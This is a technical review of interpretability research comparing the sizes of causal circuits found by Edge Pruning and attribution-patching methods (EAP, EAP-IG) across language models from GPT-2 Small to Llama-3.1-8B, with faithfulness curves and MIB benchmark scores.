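The CodeLlama instruction circuit's size relative to a GPT-2 Small circuit depends heavily on which GPT-2 circuit is used. The table shows the ratio of CodeLlama circuit edges to GPT-2 circuit edges, and how many times smaller the CodeLlama circuit is as a fraction of its graph.

| GPT-2 Small circuit | Edges | CodeLlama's count, relative to this | Fraction smaller by a factor of |
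|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Edge Pruning (*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*) | about 1,700 | 0.6 | 195 |
| IOI, found by hand (Conmy and colleagues' edge list) | 1,041 | 1.0 | 119 |
| IOI, ACDC (Bhaskar and colleagues) | about 1,040 | 1.0 | 119 |
| IOI, ACDC (Conmy and colleagues) | 443 | 2.3 | 50 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues) | about 390 | 2.7 | 45 |
| Pronouns, Edge Pruning (*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*) | about 364 | 2.9 | 42 |
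| IOI, Edge Pruning (Zhang and colleagues) | 256 to 268 | about 4 | about 30 |
| Greater-Than, ACDC (Conmy and colleagues) | 68 | 15 | 8 |

The hand-made IOI circuit and the CodeLlama circuit coincidentally both have exactly 1,041 edges (second row). Conmy and colleagues got the IOI count when they translated that circuit into edges by connecting every head in one functional group to every head in the next, along with the MLP blocks.

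The fraction is smaller for CodeLlama in every row, but this was almost certain because its graph is so much larger. In that graph, 1,041 edges are a smaller fraction of the total than nine edges are in GPT-2 Small's.

The table includes pairs in which the larger model's circuit has more edges and pairs in which it has fewer. The fairest comparison is probably between the 390-edge circuit in GPT-2 Small and the 1,041-edge circuit in CodeLlama-13B, because the same researchers found both with the same method. The CodeLlama-13B circuit has about 2.7 times as many edges. But Edge Pruning's IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small alone range from 256 to about 1,700 edges, a factor of more than six. The choice of settings and faithfulness requirement can therefore affect the count more than the difference between these two models does.

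Apart from model size, the two searches differ in task and prompt length. IOI requires the model to find and copy a name, while Boolean expressions require it to combine several values in the right order, which could well take more edges in any model. The Boolean prompts are longer, with limits of 64 tokens for instructions and 72 for solved examples, compared with one or two short sentences in IOI.

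Faithfulness is also hard to compare. Bhaskar and colleagues matched the 390-edge circuit to ACDC's by KL divergence and logit difference, but report accuracy and matching answers for CodeLlama. There is no obvious way to convert a KL divergence on IOI into a percentage match on Boolean expressions, such as CodeLlama's 90%. The CodeLlama search also used 6,000 prompts in total, compared with up to 96,000 draws from the dataset for GPT-2 Small, so a longer search might have found a smaller circuit.

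Running both models on IOI, with the same corrupted prompts and faithfulness target, would give a cleaner comparison, but Bhaskar and colleagues ran CodeLlama-13B only on Boolean expressions. Each CodeLlama-13B search takes 1,120 GPU-hours, so searching at ten sparsity targets on one task would take 11,200, more than twice the estimated total for their whole project.

Later work has applied Edge Pruning only to small models. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* reports results for Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, but only for its own node-based method, because the earlier methods require too much computation. The evidence from Edge Pruning therefore supports a smaller fraction of edges in CodeLlama-13B than in GPT-2 Small, but it can't establish that larger models need more edges for the same task.

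### How much a circuit varies between runs

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 Small 12 times per task with different random seeds, and any two of the resulting circuits typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges. This is evidence that a task does not depend on one particular set of edges, even though edge counts can suggest that it does. They aimed for sparsities of 97.5% on IOI, 97% on pronouns and 99% on Greater-Than, which correspond to about 810, 970 and 320 edges.

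Two IOI circuits with 810 edges each would therefore share about 540 to 670 edges, so someone who had explained every edge in one would still have 140 to 270 to explain in the other.

One possible reason is redundancy: GPT-2 Small has backup heads that can take over when others fail, so different circuits could include different heads for the same job. Another is that the sparsity target allowed edges that hardly matter. About 390 edges were enough to match ACDC on IOI, so a circuit with 810 may contain many that the search could have swapped for others with little effect on performance. The overlap figures alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

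Bhaskar and colleagues also removed each edge of a circuit in turn, once from the circuit and once from the full model, and compared the effects. Edges that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit, but some edges had a small effect in the circuit and none in the full model. This is consistent with redundancy, since the full model may have had a backup for those edges. They recommend checking any finding about a circuit on the full model too.

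Another way to check whether a circuit is the only one for a task is to run the model with only the edges the circuit leaves out and measure its accuracy, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) does. If the model can still do the task, the original circuit is sufficient but not necessary.

In CodeLlama-13B, the instruction and few-shot circuits share 653 edges, whereas two random circuits of the same sizes would share fewer than one on average. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses largely the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. However, the shared edges are only 35% of the edges found in either circuit. The circuits' different sizes limit this share to 71% at most, but 35% is still below the usual range for GPT-2 Small circuits found with different seeds.

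The lower figure could mean that the model handles the two kinds of prompt partly in different ways, or that separate searches vary more on CodeLlama-13B than on GPT-2 Small, even with identical prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues report only one circuit for each kind of prompt, so they don't measure this variation. Their tests of each circuit on the other kind of prompt are stronger evidence for a shared mechanism, because they don't require the two searches to pick the same edges.

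In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) used Edge Pruning to look for two separate mechanisms in a small GPT-2-style model. They trained the model on labelled sequences of vectors, with each sequence following its own hidden rule. The input mixed pieces of several sequences, and the model had to continue one of them when its label reappeared. For the first prediction after the label, the model could use only the label, but for the second it could also use the vector it had just received.

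Daniels and colleagues found a circuit of 200 edges for the first prediction and one of 40 for the second, with no edges in common. Each circuit had about five times the full model's error on its own prediction and far more error on the other. The 200-edge circuit, for example, had a squared error of 0.01 on the first prediction and 0.64 on the second. Experiments in which they gave the model misleading labels also suggested two mechanisms. However, they searched for each circuit with only one arrangement of sequences and without separate test data.

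Daniels and colleagues set the rounding cut-off to reach a target number of edges, so the sizes of these circuits again depend on the researchers' choices. The fractional sizes are also uncertain. The study reports 32,936 edges for the full model, close to the total for GPT-2 Small, but describes a model with 12 layers of 8 heads, which would have 15,355 edges with three inputs per head. The 200-edge circuit is 0.6% or 1.3% of the graph, depending on which total is right.

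## Attribution patching on models of three to eight billion parameters

Edge Pruning took 1,120 GPU-hours to find one circuit in CodeLlama-13B. Attribution patching needs far less compute because it estimates the effect of corrupting every edge at once. The circuits it finds in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters typically have thousands or tens of thousands of edges, though the method may account for part of that size.

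### How attribution patching scores an edge

Corrupting an edge and rerunning the model gives an exact measurement of the edge's effect on the task score. Attribution patching predicts this effect without the extra run. It takes the difference between what the edge carries on the two prompts and multiplies it by the gradient of the task score with respect to that content. A single backward pass computes the gradients for every component.

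In edge attribution patching (EAP), the score of an edge from node u to node v is

(z_u − z′_u) · g_v.

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the original and corrupted prompts, and g_v is the gradient of the task score with respect to the input of v. If the task score is the logit difference and an edge scores 2, corrupting that edge should lower the logit difference by about 2. This first-order estimate assumes that the task score changes linearly, with the slope it has on the original prompt.

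Since that slope can be misleading, Hanna and colleagues developed EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients. EAP-IG mixes the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each mixture, and uses the average gradient as g_v. With five steps, the mixtures contain 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the original prompt.

To build and test a circuit, a researcher sorts the edges by score, keeps the top n, corrupts the others and measures faithfulness. To find the smallest circuit that reaches a faithfulness target, the researcher repeats the test with increasing n. Some studies sort by absolute value, which also keeps edges that work against the right answer.

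Wu and Barez timed ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG on an IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large. ACDC took about five hours, while the other two each took less than ten seconds.

### How a ranking can make a circuit too large

Suppose a model's preference for Mary over John depends on three edges, which each carry a signal of 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The preference is

min(a + b, 1) + 0.3c.

Edges a and b come from two heads that both detect the repeated name, and either one alone is enough. Edge c makes a smaller, independent contribution. The full model scores 1.3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

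| Edge | True effect of corrupting it alone | EAP score | EAP-IG score (five steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

On the original prompt, a + b is 2, so a small decrease in either signal changes nothing and both gradients are saturated at 0. EAP therefore gives a and b the same score as every irrelevant edge in the model. After choosing c, it might add thousands of irrelevant edges before it reaches a or b.

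EAP-IG does better, with an average gradient of 0.4 across the five mixtures. The gradient is 1 in the mixtures with 20% and 40% of the original prompt, where a + b is 0.4 and 0.8, below the limit of 1. It is 0 in the other three. But the top two edges are now a and b, which do the same job and together recover only 1.0 of the 1.3, or 77%. With this ranking, a researcher with a target of 85% would have to keep all three edges, although a and c alone recover everything.

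A similar effect, attention self-repair, occurs inside attention heads (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*). If a head attends equally to two positions that hold the same information, lowering its attention to one shifts the weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. The output changes only if attention to both positions falls. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tested, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Edges that help determine where a head attends can therefore get scores that are much too low.

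Gradients can also overestimate an effect. In an example from the same paper, a head computes both its query and its key from a value of 3. The query is 12, the key is 15, and their product is 180. Setting the value to 0 would lower the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the full change once through the query and again through the key.

### Animacy circuits in four models

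Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used EAP-IG in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* to study how models predict whether a sentence continues with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while the corrupted prompt "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing, such as a storm. The task score is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of more than 400 nouns for things. For each model, they used 500 pairs of prompts to search for circuits and about 4,000 others to test them, including only pairs that the full model got right.

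Punzo and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. Before ranking the edges, they merged those from a sender to a head's query, key and value into one edge, so the table gives both the merged count and the number of separate edges it represents. The graph sizes can be calculated from each model's number of layers and heads, and they reproduce the 1.74% reported for Qwen 3 4B.

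| Model | Graph size (merged) | Circuit (merged) | Fraction | Circuit (separate edges) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11,611 | 1,342 | 11.6% | 3,188 | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46,326 | 4,992 | 10.8% | 12,570 | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 238,323 | 16,806 | 7.1% | 42,230 | 92% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 689,599 | 12,017 | 1.7% | 28,099 | 86% |

All three larger models have circuits with more edges than GPT-2 Small's, but those edges make up a smaller fraction of the graph, which fits the common summary. The number of circuit edges also grows faster than the number of components. Llama 3.2 3B has 4.5 times as many heads and MLP blocks as GPT-2 Small, but its circuit has 12.5 times as many edges.

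The pattern does not hold among the three larger models. Qwen's graph is almost three times the size of Llama's, but its circuit has fewer edges. This difference could come from the search, which tried sizes from 30 to 300 edges and then 20 larger sizes, each a constant multiple of the last. If those 20 sizes run up to the whole graph, the next size below Llama's 16,806-edge circuit would be about 12,000 edges. Llama's circuit also exceeded the faithfulness target, reaching 92%. A finer search might therefore have found a Llama circuit about as small as Qwen's.

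Punzo and colleagues also tested the circuits on sentences from another dataset. Qwen's circuit chose the right kind of noun only 33% of the time, compared with 70% to 95% for the others. The researchers suggest that it may be more sensitive to new data because it is much smaller than the other circuits. However, it is smaller only as a fraction of its model, and its 12,017 edges are about nine times as many as in the GPT-2 Small circuit, which had the best accuracy on the new sentences.

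Breaking the behaviour takes far fewer edges than reproducing it. When Punzo and colleagues corrupted only the 20 highest-ranked merged edges, faithfulness fell below 10% in all four models. It stayed at or above 58% when they corrupted any of the other sets of 20 they tried, from ranks 21 to 200. One of the top edges runs from the embedding to the first MLP block. Corrupting such an early edge can destroy verb information that many later components need, so a short list of critical edges does not necessarily explain how the model uses that information.

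Searches with three different sets of prompts produced circuits that shared at least 80% of their combined edges, compared with 50% to 70% for Edge Pruning on GPT-2 Small. Consistency across prompt sets doesn't show that the circuits are as small as they could be, because the same ranking error can occur in every run. In the example with three edges, EAP-IG would rank a and b above c each time.

### Gender and arithmetic circuits in 7B and 8B models

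Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B to compare predictions based on factual gender with predictions based on stereotypes. Predicting "she" after "The sister is nice, isn't" relies on factual gender, while predicting it after "The nurse is nice, isn't" relies on a stereotype. They tried circuits of 10,000 edges, 20,000, 30,000 and so on until one recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

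They call these circuits "quite small", since 10,000 edges are under 1% of the graph and even 100,000 are under 7%. Yet 10,000 edges would be almost a third of GPT-2 Small's graph, and are nearly ten times the number in the CodeLlama circuit. Because 10,000 was the smallest size they tried, their search could not have found a circuit of a few hundred edges, like those that Edge Pruning finds for pronouns in GPT-2 Small.

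Circuits for stereotypes often worked well on factual prompts and vice versa. Veloso and Schütze take this as evidence for their main conclusion, that the model entangles the two. Circuit size could affect this conclusion too, because a circuit with many surplus edges is more likely to include some that another task uses.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found signs of this effect in Qwen3-8B. When they fixed every circuit at 2.5% of the edges, the circuit for writing out a formula in words, such as "two times one plus three", recovered 48% of the model's performance on arithmetic, compared with 60% for the arithmetic circuit. When they instead took the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness above 85%, the circuits for writing out formulas did worse on other tasks, probably because they no longer had the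 extra edges. Arithmetic and language tasks remained broadly separate at 2.5%, at 5% and when the size varied by task.

Kisako and colleagues give circuit sizes as percentages of the model's edges. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so a 2.5% circuit has about 50,600 edges and a 5% circuit about 101,000 if each query head has its own key and value inputs. Counting shared inputs once roughly halves both figures. The table shows how faithful the 2.5% circuits were in three Qwen models, with key and value inputs counted separately for each query head.

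| Task | Qwen3-1.7B (about 7,900 edges) | Qwen3-4B (about 50,600 edges) | Qwen3-8B (about 50,600 edges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Word problems | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Writing a formula in words | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Writing a formula in digits | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Finding the first step of a calculation | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
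| Finding the head word of a phrase | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| Gendered pronouns | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Naming a category ("roses" and "flower") | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

In Qwen3-8B, the same 50,600 edges are too few to reach 85% on four of the tasks and may be far more than necessary on the other six. A fixed fraction is therefore a poor estimate of how many edges a particular task needs.

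Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have the same number of layers and heads, so 2.5% of the edges is the same number in both. Their circuits' faithfulness differs by no more than 0.06 on nine of the ten tasks. Doubling the parameters by widening the layers thus made little difference to the faithfulness of circuits of a given size.

The comparison with Qwen3-1.7B supports the common summary less well. On arithmetic in digits, a circuit of about 7,900 edges in that model is as faithful as one of 50,600 edges in Qwen3-4B. The larger model's circuit has more than six times as many edges (about five times as many if shared inputs are counted once), but it is the same fraction of the model's edges. On some other tasks, the larger model's circuit is more faithful at the same fraction, so a smaller fraction might be enough to match the 1.7B model. In naming categories, though, Qwen3-1.7B is right only 30% of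 the time, compared with 79% for Qwen3-4B, so the two circuits reproduce quite different levels of accuracy.

### Circuits for a single prompt

Wu and Barez look for circuits that explain a model's answer to one particular question, including multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The usual recovered share is unstable on single questions. On one marketing question, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, so a circuit that scored 0.10 recovered more than 200% of the 0.12 gap.

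They therefore use Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF). With b and b′ for the full model's scores on the original and corrupted prompts, and m for the circuit's score, it is

1 − min(|b − m| / |b − b′|, 1).

A circuit has an NDF of 0.4 if it recovers 40% of the gap or overshoots to 160%. The circuit for the marketing question has an NDF of 0.

To find small circuits, Wu and Barez use a best-of-N search:

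1. GPT-4o writes nine paraphrases of the question.
2. EAP-IG ranks all the edges ten times, once for the original question and once for each paraphrase.
3. The program takes the same number of top edges from each ranking, which gives ten circuits.
4. It tests all ten circuits on the original question and keeps the one with the highest NDF.

The paraphrases produce slightly different scores, which can add an important edge that the original ranking placed just below the cutoff. For arithmetic, the program reorders the numbers instead of paraphrasing.

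In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the best of ten circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the graph) reached an average NDF of about 0.6 on MMLU. Ordinary EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges, more than half the graph, to match that. Wu and Barez also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multiplication and astronomy questions, where 5,000 edges (0.3%) were enough for an average NDF of 0.4. Ordinary EAP-IG did not reach 0.4 even with 300,000 edges (19%).

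Judging by ordinary EAP-IG alone, Llama-3-8B would seem to need more than 300,000 edges to reach an NDF of 0.4, but the best-of-N circuit reaches it with 5,000. However, 0.4 is a low threshold. Random circuits score 0.1 to 0.2 on multiple-choice questions, and the animacy and gender studies required 80% or 85% faithfulness. The 5,000 edges therefore explain only part of how the model answers.

Wu and Barez also choose the best circuit using the same question and score that they report, which favours circuits that score well by chance. Chance alone can't explain the result, though, because in the 1B model the best of ten random circuits scored near 0.2 on astronomy questions until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges.

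### Single-prompt and task-wide counts

A circuit for one prompt can omit edges that a circuit for the whole task needs only for other prompts. Wu and Barez compared the two kinds on IOI in GPT-2 Small. On average, only 30% to 50% of the edges in a single-prompt circuit also appeared in the task-wide circuit, and the overlap between circuits was about 30% of their combined edges. Two 500-edge circuits with that overlap would share about 230 edges and contain about 770 distinct edges in total. Finding a few thousand edges for one astronomy question therefore doesn't show how many the model uses for astronomy questions in general.

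Searching for a circuit is harder with one prompt because the scores are noisy, and averaging them over many prompts reduces the noise. With 1,000 edges, EAP-IG's task-wide circuit recovered about 65% of GPT-2 Small's performance on IOI, while its single-prompt circuits averaged less than 50%. The measures also differ, because in a task-wide average a prompt on which the circuit overshoots can offset one on which it falls short, whereas NDF penalises both. Single-prompt and task-wide counts therefore shouldn't appear on the same size scale, even for the same model.

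Single-prompt results are still useful for judging the method. Ordinary EAP-IG and the best-of-N search use the same prompts and the same measure, so the gap between 300,000 and 5,000 edges comes from how they choose edges.

### How much better rankings could help

Task-wide circuits show a similar gap. In the IOI comparison by Zhang, Geng and colleagues, EAP-IG needed more than 20 times as many edges as Edge Pruning. The animacy and gender circuits come from ordinary EAP-IG rankings, so they too could be many times larger than necessary.

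The excess may also differ between models, which would distort comparisons. If EAP-IG's circuit for Llama 3.2 3B were three times as inflated as its circuit for GPT-2 Small, the true growth in circuit size on the animacy task would be about fourfold, close to the growth in the number of components, instead of 12.5-fold.

As one remedy, Edin and colleagues propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which changes the backward pass in three ways. It spreads attention more evenly, so that competing positions no longer cancel each other's gradients. It treats the rescaling in each normalisation step as fixed. Where two signals are multiplied, it halves the gradient to avoid counting a change twice.

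On the MIB benchmark, GIM scored higher than EAP-IG on all five tasks for Llama-3.1-8B for task performance recovered across a range of circuit sizes. On difficult science questions, it scored 1.65, compared with 0.98 for EAP-IG. But a score above 1 means that the circuits outperform the full model instead of matching it. GIM was only about as good as EAP-IG at finding circuits that closely match the model, so there is little reason to expect it to greatly shrink circuits chosen for faithfulness.

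Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead try to make the estimate for each component more accurate. If δ is the change in a component's output and g is the gradient, the ordinary estimate of the effect is g · δ. They add the next term,

½ δᵀHδ,

where H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes along the way. Computing this term takes one additional backward pass. For large changes, they split δ into several steps and correct each one.

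The errors below are averages over the five most important components, expressed as percentages of the range of true effects. On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error from 19.8% to 3.5% with five steps. On Greater-Than, the error fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, but on factual recall it fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%. In Gemma-2-9B, the error on factual recall fell from 60.8% to 56.9%.

More accurate scores can change which components a circuit includes. In GPT-2 Small, one head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest effect on IOI, but attribution patching ranked it 27th and the correction moved it to 12th. But attribution patching had already found 19 of the 20 most important heads, so the correction added only one.

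Zhang and Wang applied the correction to heads and MLP components. Extending it to edges would not solve the problem of redundancy, because the correction estimates the effect of changing one component at a time. In the example with three edges, even a perfect correction would give both a and b their true individual effect of 0. To find the two-edge circuit, a method has to test edges in combination, as Edge Pruning and the best-of-N search do.

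## How faithfulness changes as edges are added

Most of the circuit sizes given so far are single measurements of how many edges a circuit had when it reached one faithfulness target. A size-faithfulness curve plots the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes. The circuit size for a given target is the number of edges at which the curve first reaches that target.

### Reading a curve

Elimadi used EAP-IG to measure faithfulness in GPT-2 Small at 16 circuit sizes, from a single edge to the whole graph. The table shows most of the upper part of the curve for the version given ordinary further training.

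| Edges kept | Fraction of graph | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.1% | −1.08 | 0.38 |
| 128 | 0.4% | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.8% | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 512 | 1.6% | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4,000 | 12% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 8,000 | 25% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 16,000 | 49% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 32,491 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

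Faithfulness on IOI climbs steeply up to about 1,000 edges and then almost levels off, with the next 7,000 edges adding only four percentage points. Small changes in the faithfulness target therefore affect the reported size much more on the flat part of the curve. Every target from 74% to 87% gives a size between 512 and 1,000 edges, but raising the target from 89% to 90% doubles the size from 2,000 to 4,000 edges.

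The shape of the faithfulness curve also affects comparisons between tasks. At a faithfulness target of 85%, the IOI circuit has 1,000 edges, about eight times as many as the Greater-Than circuit's 128. At 95%, it has 16,000 edges, twice as many as the Greater-Than circuit's 8,000.

Adding edges can make a circuit less faithful. On Greater-Than, faithfulness drops from 0.94 to 0.87 between 2,000 and 4,000 edges. The IOI curve starts far below zero, which means the smallest circuits give the wrong name an even larger advantage over the right one than the fully corrupted model does. Elimadi suspects the negative values come from ranking edges by absolute score, which lets in edges that work against the right answer.

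### Two models that tie at 85%

The other version of GPT-2 Small in Elimadi's experiment started from the same checkpoint and was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, but half the weight in its training loss came from adversarial inputs. To make these inputs, a ten-step search shifted the token embeddings a short distance in whatever direction worsened the model's predictions most. Both versions get more than 99% of the IOI prompts right, so a difference in circuit size can't be explained by one version being worse at the task.

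| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Which model has the smaller circuit depends on the faithfulness target. At 70%, the standard model does. At 80% and 85%, the targets that Tigges et al. and Hanna et al. used, the circuits are the same size. At 95%, the standard model needs eight times as many edges as the other model.

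Each number is the first tested size that reached the target, and the tested sizes roughly double at each step. The standard model could therefore have reached 95% anywhere between 8,000 and 16,000 edges, and the other model anywhere between 1,000 and 2,000, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 16. The two models do seem to tie at 85%, since linear interpolation between the tested sizes gives roughly 900 edges for both.

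The eightfold gap also depends on using the size at which each curve first reaches 95%. The adversarially trained model reaches 0.97 at 2,000 edges, falls to 0.92 at 4,000 and recovers to 0.98 at 8,000. If the circuit had to stay above 95% at every larger size tested, the gap would be twofold, with 8,000 edges against 16,000.

The direction of the result is better supported than its size. Elimadi trained three more adversarial models, using weaker attacks or giving the attacks less weight, and all three passed the same robustness checks. They reached 90% with 1,000 or 2,000 edges and 95% with 2,000. In a new pair trained on different text, the two models reached 90% with 1,000 and 4,000 edges respectively, and 95% with 2,000 and 8,000.

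It is less clear whether the adversarially trained models contain smaller circuits or just circuits that EAP-IG finds more easily. EAP-IG estimates each edge's effect from gradients at points between the embeddings of two prompts. Training a model to withstand shifts in its embeddings could make those gradients more reliable, and better edge rankings would shorten the flat part of the curve even if the smallest possible circuit stayed the same size. Edge Pruning found IOI circuits of about 260 edges with at least 85% faithfulness even in the original GPT-2 Small. Running it on both of Elimadi's models would help distinguish the two explanations.

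Studies can report different circuit sizes even when they use the same method, architecture and target. With EAP-IG, Zhang, Geng and colleagues needed 6,498 edges to reach 85% on IOI, while Elimadi needed 1,000. Part of that gap may come from the circuit sizes tested. To the nearest edge, 6,498 is 20% of the graph, and if the next smaller size tested was 10%, the circuit could have reached 85% anywhere between 3,249 and 6,498 edges. Differences in prompts and in the model's further training could explain some of the rest.

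### Fraction, count and logarithm

Within one model, plotting fractions of edges instead of counts only changes the labels on the horizontal axis. Switching that axis from linear to logarithmic changes the plot much more. In GPT-2 Small, the first 1,000 edges take up 3% of a linear axis and two-thirds of a logarithmic one.

The choice of axis can reverse a comparison. Elimadi calculated the area under each IOI curve on a logarithmic axis and got 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one. The maximum is about 10.4, and negative values at small sizes pull both areas down. The standard model has the larger area because it does better between 64 and 512 edges. On a linear axis from 0 to 1, the same measurements give about 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the adversarially trained one. The order changes because nearly all of the linear axis lies above 1,000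 edges.

The logarithmic area also depends on how the program builds its smallest circuits. Taking the top edges can leave disconnected pieces. When Elimadi added edges so that the circuit stayed connected, EAP-IG's area on IOI rose by 0.81, three times the gap between the two models.

For models with different graph sizes, counts and fractions give different pictures. If k is the number of edges in the circuit and N the number in the graph, then

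log(k/N) = log k − log N.

On a logarithmic axis, converting edge counts to fractions shifts each model's curve left by log N, where N is the model's number of possible edges, without changing its shape. Llama-3.1-8B has 49 times as many possible edges as GPT-2 Small, so its curve shifts left by log 49 more.

Larger models are commonly said to have circuits with more edges but a smaller fraction of the model's total. At a given faithfulness target, this is true if the Llama circuit has between 1 and 49 times as many edges as the smaller model's circuit. Because the two models' faithfulness curves may have different shapes, that ratio could be 2 at one target and 20 at another.

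### A score for the whole curve

The benchmark *MIB* avoids picking a target by averaging over circuit sizes. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of a circuit with a fraction k of the model's edges. The benchmark's two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best. A circuit that scores above the full model raises CPR but worsens CMD.

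To let methods that select nodes or neurons compete with methods that select edges, the benchmark uses a weighted edge count:

|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|,

where the sum runs over the circuit's edges from a node u to a node v. N_u is the set of neurons in u's output, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. Selecting a whole node counts as selecting all its outgoing edges. If a node has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit includes a quarter of its neurons, they count as 25 edges. Dividing the total by the graph size gives k.

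The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes and joins the points with straight lines. The next table converts those sizes into edge counts, with three inputs per head, and gives each measurement's weight.

| Fraction | Edges in GPT-2 Small | Edges in Llama-3.1-8B | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 1,593 | 0.05% |
| 0.2% | 65 | 3,186 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 162 | 7,964 | 0.4% |
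| 1% | 325 | 15,929 | 0.75% |
| 2% | 650 | 31,858 | 2% |
| 5% | 1,625 | 79,644 | 4% |
| 10% | 3,249 | 159,288 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 6,498 | 318,576 | 20% |
| 50% | 16,246 | 796,441 | 40% |
| 100% | 32,491 | 1,592,881 | 25% |

The circuit with half of the model's edges has 800 times as much weight as the one with 0.1%. Sizes below 0.1% have no weight because the grid starts there, which would exclude both CodeLlama-13B circuits from Edge Pruning (0.027% and 0.038%). Even with an exact integral, sizes below 0.1% could change CMD by at most 0.001 if faithfulness lies between 0 and 1, and the benchmark reports two decimal places.

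So CMD is a reasonable way to compare methods on one model, which is its purpose, but a poor way to find out how many edges a task needs.

### The same task in four models

*MIB* applies the same methods to IOI in four models. The table gives the resulting CMD values and the graph sizes, calculated using the formula for three inputs per head.

| Model | Graph size | EAP-IG | EAP | Node-level attribution patching |
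|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,491 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 179,749 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 74,218 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,592,881 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

Llama has the best score for all three methods, though there is no clear trend among the other models. This is consistent with larger graphs needing a smaller fraction of their edges, but it does not show how many edges they need. If faithfulness stayed at 0 until a circuit had 5% of the edges and then jumped to 1, CMD would be 0.034. If it jumped at 2%, CMD would be 0.014. When rounded, these values equal the EAP-IG scores for GPT-2 Small and Llama, respectively. But 5% of GPT-2 Small's edges is 1,625 and 2% of Llama's is 31,858, so Llama could get the better score with a circuit about twenty times as large. Real curves rise gradually, so these edge counts are illustrative, not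 estimates of the actual circuit sizes.

On other tasks, Llama, the largest model, does worse than the smaller models even when circuit size is measured as a fraction of edges. In multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt contains the answer, EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.08 for Qwen, 0.06 for Gemma and 0.14 for Llama. On easy school science questions, the scores are 0.04 for Gemma and 0.11 for Llama. If larger models always needed a smaller fraction of their edges, Llama should have the lowest scores on both tasks. However, there were only 110 training examples for the colour questions, so noisy rankings may partly explain those scores.

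A shared task later in 2025 invited other teams to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new circuit-finding methods from three teams. One team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the training data, reserved part of the circuit for edges that help the right answer, and chose edges with an optimisation program instead of taking the top ones. On IOI it scored 0.02 for GPT-2 Small, 0.01 for Qwen, 0.04 for Gemma and 0.01 for Llama, nearly the same as EAP-IG. On the colour questions it scored 0.08 for Qwen, 0.07 for Gemma and 0.45 for Llama, the largest model, which again had the worst score.

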